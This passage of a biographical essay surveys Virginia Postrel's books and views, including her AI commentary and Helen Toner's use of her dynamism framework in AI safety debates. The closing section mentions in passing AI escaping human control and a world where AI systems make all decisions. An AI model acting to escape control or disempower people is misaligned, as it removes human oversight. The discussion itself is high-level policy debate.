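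Mark Greif made a more damaging criticism in his review of *The Substance of Style* for The American Prospect, where he accused Postrel of starting with aesthetics and ending with a defence of consumerism. His best evidence was her argument that a business with a distinctive image should be free to dismiss people whose style did not fit it. She compared forcing it to keep them to forcing a newspaper to publish articles it disagreed with. Greif replied that this sacrificed individual style, which her book celebrated, to the company's style. Her comparison works for a small restaurant that sells its atmosphere, if a waiter can easily find another job, but it is much less convincing for the largest employer in a small town.

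The dress historian Anne Hollander doubted that shoppers had as much choice as Postrel thought. Postrel had written that people could now buy a wristwatch in any size, shape or colour. Hollander (2003), in *The Glittering Jumble*, answered that nobody could buy an elegant bracelet watch with all twelve numbers, because the trade thought a full set belonged on a leather or nylon strap. In her view, manufacturers sold endless versions of whatever was in fashion, and Postrel praised this variety without judging whether any of it was good. Although the watch is only one anecdote, it shows a weakness in the book's evidence. Postrel reported that one chain of shops stocked 1,500 kinds of drawer pull, but a particular customer might still not have found the one she wanted.

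The book still got much more attention from the general press than her first. The New York Times, which had disappointed her by not reviewing *The Future and Its Enemies*, put *The Substance of Style* on its list of notable books for 2003.

### The Power of Glamour

Postrel's third book, *The Power of Glamour*, grew out of her second, by way of an essay for a 2004 exhibition catalogue at the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art and a talk at that year's TED conference. Simon & Schuster published it in November 2013. Postrel treats glamour, which most people associate with film stars and expensive clothes, as a form of nonverbal persuasion that makes an audience long for a different life and think "if only I could live in that house" or "if only I could belong to that group."

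She argues that all glamour has three elements. It promises escape and transformation, it hides effort, cost and flaws, and it keeps enough mystery for people to imagine themselves in the picture. The wind turbine, one of the icons she discusses, has all three. A photograph of white blades on a green hill suggests a future of clean and plentiful energy. It leaves out the power lines, repair crews and windless days. Because the turbine is far away and nobody is in the frame, viewers can fill in the rest of that future themselves.

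Glamour depends on the audience as much as on the object. Norman Podhoretz's memoir made Postrel want to edit a magazine, while most readers found him slightly ridiculous. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Decoding Glamour*, Postrel writes that glamour "is fragile because perceptions change". Glamour differs from charisma, which depends on personal magnetism, because people usually find glamour in something remote and impersonal.

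The example of Podhoretz also supports Postrel in a dispute with earlier writers. According to a review in Iowa City Public Library's catalogue entry for *The Power of Glamour*, the art critic John Berger thought glamour was a product of social envy, and the historian Stephen Gundle thought it offered an escapist fantasy of moving up in the world. Postrel agrees that glamour is escapist, but says it can also sharpen ambition and give people hope. She has since made a point close to Berger's, telling Lindsey that Instagram presents the lives of the richest fifth of Americans as normal, so people who are doing well by any mid-twentieth-century standard feel left behind.

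The novelist and critic D. J. Taylor reviewed the book in The Wall Street Journal. He accepted her distinctions between glamour, charisma and sex appeal but thought she relied too much on other people's opinions. The Week's *Also of interest...in glamour and its discontents* reports his complaint about a stream of "not very illuminating" remarks from artists and other notable people. A book about longing has to quote some people, because the only way to learn what they long for is to ask them or read what they have written. But a designer calling something glamorous does not show that glamour requires all three elements.

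To show that, Postrel would have had to look for things with only two of the elements and check whether they still produce the longing. Instead, she collected cases that fit. She wanted a theory that would explain, in words that First Things' *Glamour* quotes, "how Jackie Kennedy is like the Chrysler Building", and why some people find glamour in nuns or *Star Trek*. A theory that broad is more useful for noticing what a picture leaves out than for predicting what an audience will find glamorous next.

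### The Fabric of Civilization

Postrel came from a textile town, and her fourth book is a history of cloth from prehistory to the near future. She wrote it with a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports books that explain science and technology to the public, and did some of the research as a guest scholar at the Centre for Textile Research in Copenhagen. Basic Books published it in November 2020.

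The book starts from the idea that cloth is a technology people no longer notice. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had said that a sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic. Postrel writes that "any sufficiently familiar technology is indistinguishable from nature". Even cotton and wool, which people think of as natural, are the result of long human effort to change plants and animals. Her chapters follow cloth from fibre through thread, weaving and dye to the merchants who traded it, the people who wore it and the scientists now trying to improve it.

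The chapter on thread makes the best case for the idea, because it estimates how long spinning took, and hardly anyone in a rich country has ever done that work. By the book's estimates, a Roman toga took about 40 kilometres of wool yarn. Spinning that much by hand, before any weaving, took around 900 hours, or more than four months at eight hours a day, six days a week. The denim for a pair of jeans takes about 10 kilometres of cotton yarn, which would take roughly 100 hours to spin on a traditional Indian wheel. These figures would vary with the skill of the spinner and the thickness of the yarn, but even at twice the speed, spinning the yarn for a toga would take more than two months.

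The hours needed to spin thread by hand help to explain why the Industrial Revolution began with spinning machines, and why machine-made thread briefly made the Luddites prosperous. Thread was scarce because it took so much labour, most of it by women, and a faster way to make it affected almost everything people wore.

Postrel supports the larger claim in the book's subtitle, *How Textiles Made the World*, by showing what else came out of the textile business. Dyers learned much practical chemistry before chemistry was a science, and cloth merchants needed credit and reliable accounts to trade over long distances. The historian Judith Flanders, writing in The Wall Street Journal, was persuaded that the textile trade had influenced double-entry bookkeeping. "Influenced" is the right word, because Italian merchants also kept accounts for many other goods and would have found the method useful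 without cloth.

Reviewers' most common complaint was that the book's descriptions of how cloth is put together were hard to follow. Dana Thomas, in The New York Times Book Review, and the Asian Review of Books both made this complaint, though they admired the book. The problem matters because Postrel wants readers to see the ingenuity in a piece of fabric, and they can't if they don't understand how it is made. Weaving is also much easier to learn at a loom than from a page. Postrel has been president of the Southern California Handweavers' Guild, and someone who knows the movements that well may find it hard to tell where a beginner will get lost.

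## Essays since 2022, and artificial intelligence

Postrel's Bloomberg column ended in 2022. She now publishes a Substack newsletter and writes a history column for Works in Progress, a magazine about economic and technological progress. She also makes a podcast with Charles C. Mann, who wrote *1491*, a history of the Americas before Columbus.

Postrel's podcast, Everyday Abundance, grew out of a conference session in October 2025 where she interviewed Mann about the systems that supply electricity, water, food and public health. Postrel (2026) told subscribers in *Everyday Abundance* that the Abundance Institute, a small organisation based largely in Utah, had agreed to fund it. The first three of eight episodes had come out by June 2026. Each gives the history of the inventions behind an ordinary activity, such as brushing teeth or doing laundry. The episode on grocery shopping covers packaged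 goods, self-service shops, the shopping trolley and the barcode. Postrel told Lindsey that people talk as if computers were the only technology.

Her Works in Progress column has the same purpose. The first, in the magazine's first print edition in January 2026, was about *Nova Reperta*, a set of 19 engravings from 1588 that celebrated discoveries and processes new to Europeans. She treats it as one of the earliest arguments for progress, made before the telescope or the microscope. The second was about early television, which needed programmes to attract viewers, viewers to attract advertisers, and advertisers to pay for the programmes. The third was about disposable nappies. She could not get a factory tour for it because the manufacturers are so secretive.

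Postrel publishes the newsletter irregularly. She posted twelve times between April 2025 and mid-February 2026, and five of those posts reprinted older work. Some posts are about policy and others are about books. In July 2023 she argued that Californians use the word "homelessness" for two problems, a shortage of housing and disorder in public places, and that building homes for people who live quietly in their cars does not address complaints about disorder. In April 2026 she praised the philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein's *The Mattering Instinct* for recognising that people find meaning in different ways, through achievement, other people, religion or competition. She thought Goldstein should have said more about when competition is harmless, as in sport, and when it is not.

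### A theory about 1970

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, asked Postrel in 2025 why Americans had turned against technology around 1970, when earlier bursts of progress had made people want more. Postrel (2025), in *Why the Anti-Promethean Backlash?*, tried to answer him. The title borrows Lindsey's phrase for a cultural turn away from technologies that increase human power over the physical world. (In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans.)

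Lindsey had offered two explanations. As people became more secure, they cared less about goods and more about self-expression, and as they acquired more, they worried more about losing it. Postrel doubted both. Elections and markets gave little sign that people wanted less safety or fewer possessions, and she thought fear for physical safety was a major cause of the backlash. It was also unclear whether richer people fear losses more than poorer people do. Neither explanation showed why the backlash came in 1970 rather than 1950. The columnist Megan McArdle had suggested that progress becomes less exciting as it goes on, because a third bathroom doesn't change a family's life the way its first indoor one did.

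Postrel at first thought that Crawford was wrong and that the Industrial Revolution had produced a similar backlash. John Ruskin, William Morris and other Victorians deplored industry and idealised the Middle Ages. But their ideas influenced churches and wallpaper much more than factories. While many people were still poor, the important arguments were about how to share what industry produced. In the United States even the intellectual backlash was small.

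She then looked for what was different about Americans who were young in the 1960s and 1970s. Congress had severely restricted immigration in 1924 and did not reverse this until 1965, so people born from the late 1920s onwards grew up among few newcomers looking for a second chance. Postrel hypothesizes that this made them complacent about prosperity and receptive to the idea that growth had gone too far. She later found that immigrants' share of the population reached its lowest point in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day. Migration within the country had also slowed.

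The coincidence in 1970 is weaker evidence than it looks. If attitudes toward technology depend on how many immigrants people knew as children, the backlash should follow the immigrant share of twenty or thirty years earlier, not the share in the same year. The children who grew up when the share was lowest came of age in the late 1980s, and the essay does not show that they were more hostile to technology than their parents.

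California is also a difficult case for Postrel's argument that a shortage of newcomers produced complacency. Migration from other states fell after the late 1950s, then recovered in the 1980s alongside large-scale immigration from abroad, and a movement for growth controls followed this surge. Postrel attributes the controls to people who had got used to a settled state and tried to keep it that way. She may be right, but she would need to show that support for the controls came mainly from people who had grown up without immigrants, and not from homeowners of every background.

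The theory could also be tested against other countries, but the essay does not do this. About a fifth of Australia's population in 1971 had been born abroad, after twenty-five years of mass immigration. Yet that year Sydney's building workers began refusing to work on projects that threatened parks and old neighbourhoods, and in 1972 Tasmanians founded what historians usually call the first green party. Australia's experience can't refute a theory about another country, but it suggests that a cause common to rich countries was at work around 1970.

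Lindsey raised a different objection when they discussed the idea in 2026. The United States has had fifty years of mass immigration, but he did not see the restrictions being undone. Postrel answered that laws are hard to repeal once they exist. That is true, but it makes the theory difficult to test, since neither new restrictions nor the survival of old ones would count against it. Lindsey also thought that the world wars, the Holocaust and the threat of nuclear war had turned intellectuals against technology, and that their view had reached the general public by the 1960s. Postrel agreed that the First World War had ended Victorian optimism in Britain, and conceded that the full story was "more complicated".

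The essay ends hopefully. Postrel thought the country was due for a turnaround, and she had noticed that the people now campaigning for progress and abundance included many children of immigrants, though she called this observation unscientific.

### The review of Abundance

Those campaigners belong to what Postrel calls the progress and abundance movement, a loose alliance that wants to remove obstacles to producing housing, energy and other goods. She told Kabaservice that people on the centre-left tend to say "abundance", while "progress" appeals more to libertarians and Silicon Valley. The movement's best-known book is *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who want progressives to care about building things again. Postrel (2025) reviewed it for Reason in *Lawn-Sign Liberalism vs. Supply-Side Progressivism*.

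She liked much of the book. American progressives had once promised people more of everything, from wages to parks, and in the 1970s many of them turned to regulating away pollution and risk. Later Democratic governments gave people money to buy houses, education and health care while regulation kept the supply from growing, so prices rose. One of the book's examples is the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which required environmental reports on substantial government projects. In 1972 the state's Supreme Court applied it to a private developer because the project needed a permit. Activists could then use the law to delay almost any new building.

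Postrel objected to what Klein and Thompson wanted instead. They admired the governor of Pennsylvania for waiving the usual procedures after a tanker explosion destroyed a motorway bridge. The repair took 12 days, and they concluded that government should justify itself more by results than by following rules. Postrel replied that even a wise official makes serious mistakes without rules or competition to restrain him, and that the rules exist because of earlier mistakes. She complained that the book avoided the hard questions: "More what? Who decides and how? Where does feedback come from?"

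Building faster doesn't help if a government has chosen the wrong thing to build. Postrel's best example is California's high-speed railway. Klein and Thompson contrast its failure with the 23,000 miles of line that China built in the same period, but they never ask whether California needs such a railway. China has also built cities that nobody wants to live in.

Her other main example is less convincing. The Biden administration had promised 500,000 charging stations for electric cars, and Klein and Thompson worried that Donald Trump would get the credit when the stations opened. Postrel cited a Democratic pollster, Celinda Lake, who found that boasting about them pushed voters towards the Republicans. Lake said women in particular hated electric cars because they feared being stranded. But a poll of campaign messages does not measure whether drivers would use the chargers, and more chargers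 would reduce the risk of being stranded. Hybrid car sales, which Postrel also mentions, are better evidence of what people want.

Prices are not enough to decide every question about public works either. Postrel acknowledged to Kabaservice that planning outside the price system raises "really difficult questions" and suggested a carbon tax as one way for a government to use prices. The tax would make coal more expensive for power companies, but somebody would still have to decide where a transmission line may cross private land.

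Klein accepted her description of him. When they appeared together at a conference in 2022, he mentioned *The Future and Its Enemies* and told her, "I am a technocrat." The book classes technocrats as stasists, but Postrel told Kabaservice that her 1990 article, which had no separate category for them, would have put the abundance movement on the side of dynamism. The article's scheme better describes how she treats Klein and Thompson. She ended her review by calling them allies and leaving the other disagreements for later.

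### What Postrel has said about AI

Postrel has discussed AI mainly as it affects jobs, creative work and her inbox. In August 2026 she told Lindsey that she expected its effects to come slowly and be complicated. She thought some white-collar work would give way to jobs in which a person's physical presence matters. She said everyone at a conference on AI and music run by the Abundance Institute, which funds her podcast, had agreed that people would want more live concerts. One of her nephews makes expensive furniture and uses AI to run the business.

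Lindsey expected AI to increase inequality by making the most skilled people far more productive and automating much of what the lower half of office workers do. Postrel agreed that many low-productivity office jobs would go, and said she had "contempt" for the job of sending out endless press releases, though not for the people who do it. But she expected winners and losers, and did not think the gains would all go one way. A Grammy-winning producer had told the music conference that people at Princeton worried about the new tools while musicians outside such circles were already using them. So newcomers can get the tools, but there is reason to doubt that they will earn more, because the internet made publishing easy and cut Postrel's own income.

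She also predicted that colleges would split into two kinds, because students who don't want to learn can now have AI write their papers. Some would be for people who love study, and the rest would be finishing schools with football, parties and little pretence of education.

Lindsey hopes AI will eventually let many people earn enough to live on and then stop working. Postrel said Americans would nearly have reached that point already if they had not made housing scarce and tied health insurance to employment. She also wondered what people would do with their time. She said absorption in a challenging activity is an important part of a good life, and the easiest way to get it is to play video games, which people like her and Lindsey tend to consider a waste.

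Postrel and Lindsey disagreed about why Americans fear AI. Lindsey thought many people dreaded a life without work, even with a guaranteed income. Postrel said that was a worry for intellectuals, and that most people wondered how they would pay the mortgage. She compared them to the Luddites, who "were just people who didn't want to lose their jobs". The comparison is sympathetic, since she believes the Luddites had a real grievance, but it does not establish whether today's fears are correct.

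She blamed some of the gloom on journalists. Their industry had been in a depression for at least 25 years, she said, so the people reporting on AI had seen technology destroy their friends' jobs or their own. She compared their position to that of steelworkers in the 1980s. This is a plausible reason for gloomy coverage, though she didn't compare what journalists say about AI with what other people say. She also mentioned political polarisation, an ageing society and a general feeling of lost control.

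Part of this explanation conflicts with her theory about 1970. She told Lindsey that if AI had arrived in 1968 or 1970, Americans would have seen it through the history of post-war growth, much as she thought the Chinese see it now. But in her essay on the backlash, she says that young Americans who grew up with that growth were turning against technology in those years. If growth made them complacent, it's hard to see why it would also have made them welcome AI.

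*AI Slop and Human Play* (Postrel, 2025) focuses more on creative work. "Slop" is poor, inauthentic material that people use AI to produce in huge quantities. Postrel compared it to spam, which threatened to make email useless until good filters arrived, and expected AI agents to filter out slop too. She agreed that AI would replace much of what people call creativity, and wrote that nobody has an "inalienable right to get paid for routine brain work".

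Her examples are people who used AI to do things they could not have done alone. Daniel Golliher, who writes about New York's government, used an AI tool to build a simulator of the city's rent controls. He knew the rules well but needed little or no skill in programming. Greg Beato made a music video about two robots who want to be famous on YouTube. He wrote the jokes himself, while AI tools helped him with the music and pictures and taught him to use editing software.

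Postrel concluded from Beato's experience that "AIs can't play." She reasoned that chess and Go have precise rules and a finite number of moves, whereas a rapper constantly changes what words mean. The argument is weak because language models do not need a list of permitted moves; they learn from examples of how people use words, including wordplay. One writer's opinion of the tools he had in 2025 is also poor evidence of a permanent limit, as Beato recognised when he qualified his remark with "so far at least".

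Postrel's February 2026 newsletter describes a kind of slop that may be harder to filter than spam. Every other week or so, she received an email from somebody posing as a novelist. One sender, posing as J.K. Rowling, praised *The Fabric of Civilization* in some detail, even mentioning the Minoans' trade in purple wool. The science-fiction writer Neal Stephenson, whom other scammers were impersonating, could not work out what they hoped to gain. Old spam filters looked for words that were common in junk mail, but these emails use the ordinary words of a fan letter. The AI agent Postrel had predicted could still do better, for example by checking whether the address belonged to the supposed author.

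Still, Postrel is not hostile to the technology. She illustrated the post about scams with AI-generated pictures and used the AI model Claude to make an interactive map of indoor plumbing from census data. The map showed that more than 35 percent of households in North Carolina, where she was born, lacked full plumbing in 1960.

Postrel has no known statements on AI regulation, on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or on the risk of an AI catastrophe, apart from her 2024 interview with Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, for her newsletter's podcast. The notes to *Dean Ball on AI regulation* link to his article "California's Effort to Strangle AI" and to SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Her choice of guest does not establish what she thought of the bill. The segment titles of her January 2025 interview with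 James Pethokoukis, listed in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45*, cover technocrats, deregulation, Elon Musk, electric cars and California, but not AI.

### What others have done with the first book

Other people have applied *The Future and Its Enemies* to AI. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, named Postrel a "patron saint" in his 2023 manifesto for technological optimism. That shows admiration, but not which of her arguments he accepts. His firm also uses the phrase "American dynamism", which Postrel distinguished from her own idea when she spoke to Kabaservice. She said the firm's phrase meant using new technology for national security and law enforcement, and improving on the government's slow procedures for buying equipment. A company could do those things well under a central plan.

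Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has made the most detailed use of the book. She works on AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing serious harm through misuse or by escaping human control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) wanted a better account of what people dislike about some safety proposals. Critics often describe supporters of these proposals as hostile to technology or afraid of all risk, but Toner knew them as early adopters who admired the Industrial Revolution and happily made long-shot bets. She thought the real disagreement was between dynamism and stasis.

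Postrel thought several ideas in AI safety were stasist, though she did not consider AI safety itself stasist. One was the licensing of frontier models, the most advanced systems, which many people in the field favoured for some months in 2023. A licence requires a developer to get permission first, and Postrel had written that stasis "asks people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions". Another was the assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, or only one, because coordination would be easier. A third was nonproliferation, which tries to prevent misuse by limiting how many people can get dangerous technology.

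Toner's most extreme example came from a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined humanity drawing inventions from an urn that might contain a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. In this scenario, protection would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Toner disliked the paper, but thought its assumption that only control from above can deal with a sufficiently dangerous technology was common among people who work on AI safety.

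In Postrel's terms, these proposals are technocratic rather than reactionary. Many of their supporters want advanced AI and expect great benefits from it, but want to manage how it arrives. Toner uses only the broader word "stasist", though the distinction would have helped her answer the charge that AI safety is anti-technology.

Toner found that other safety proposals fit Postrel's five rules for dynamist institutions. Requiring AI companies to be open about their work and protecting whistleblowers both give people information to act on and make criticism easier. Independent auditors can check whether a company has kept its promises. Models that anyone can download let many people experiment, though Toner wanted some precautions before companies release the most powerful ones. She also liked the idea of developing defensive technologies ahead of the dangers they counter, but could not easily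 match it to any of the rules.

Toner expected safety researchers to reply that "dynamism doesn't help you if all the humans are dead or totally disempowered". She agreed, and treated such outcomes as threats to dynamism itself. A world in which AI systems made all the decisions might still have a lively economy full of inventions, but Toner would not call it dynamic, because she considers human agency central to the idea. She acknowledged that Postrel does not write about this directly. Toner's extension is reasonable, since the first of Postrel's rules is that people should be able to act on their own knowledge.

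If advanced AI could end all human experiment, a dynamist has a reason to want protection from it. But a government that prevented that by taking control of everything would also have failed. In Toner's view, preventing the worst outcomes is only the first step, and people must still be able to experiment and take risks afterwards.

Some dangers seem to need central control that would itself threaten dynamism. As with earthquakes, Postrel's rules give little help in deciding when to plan ahead. Toner argued that many dangers are grey rather than black. How bad they become depends on the society around them, so treating each one as a case for total control would also do harm. She wrote that she didn't "really have" solutions, and she offered no way to tell grey dangers from black ones in advance.
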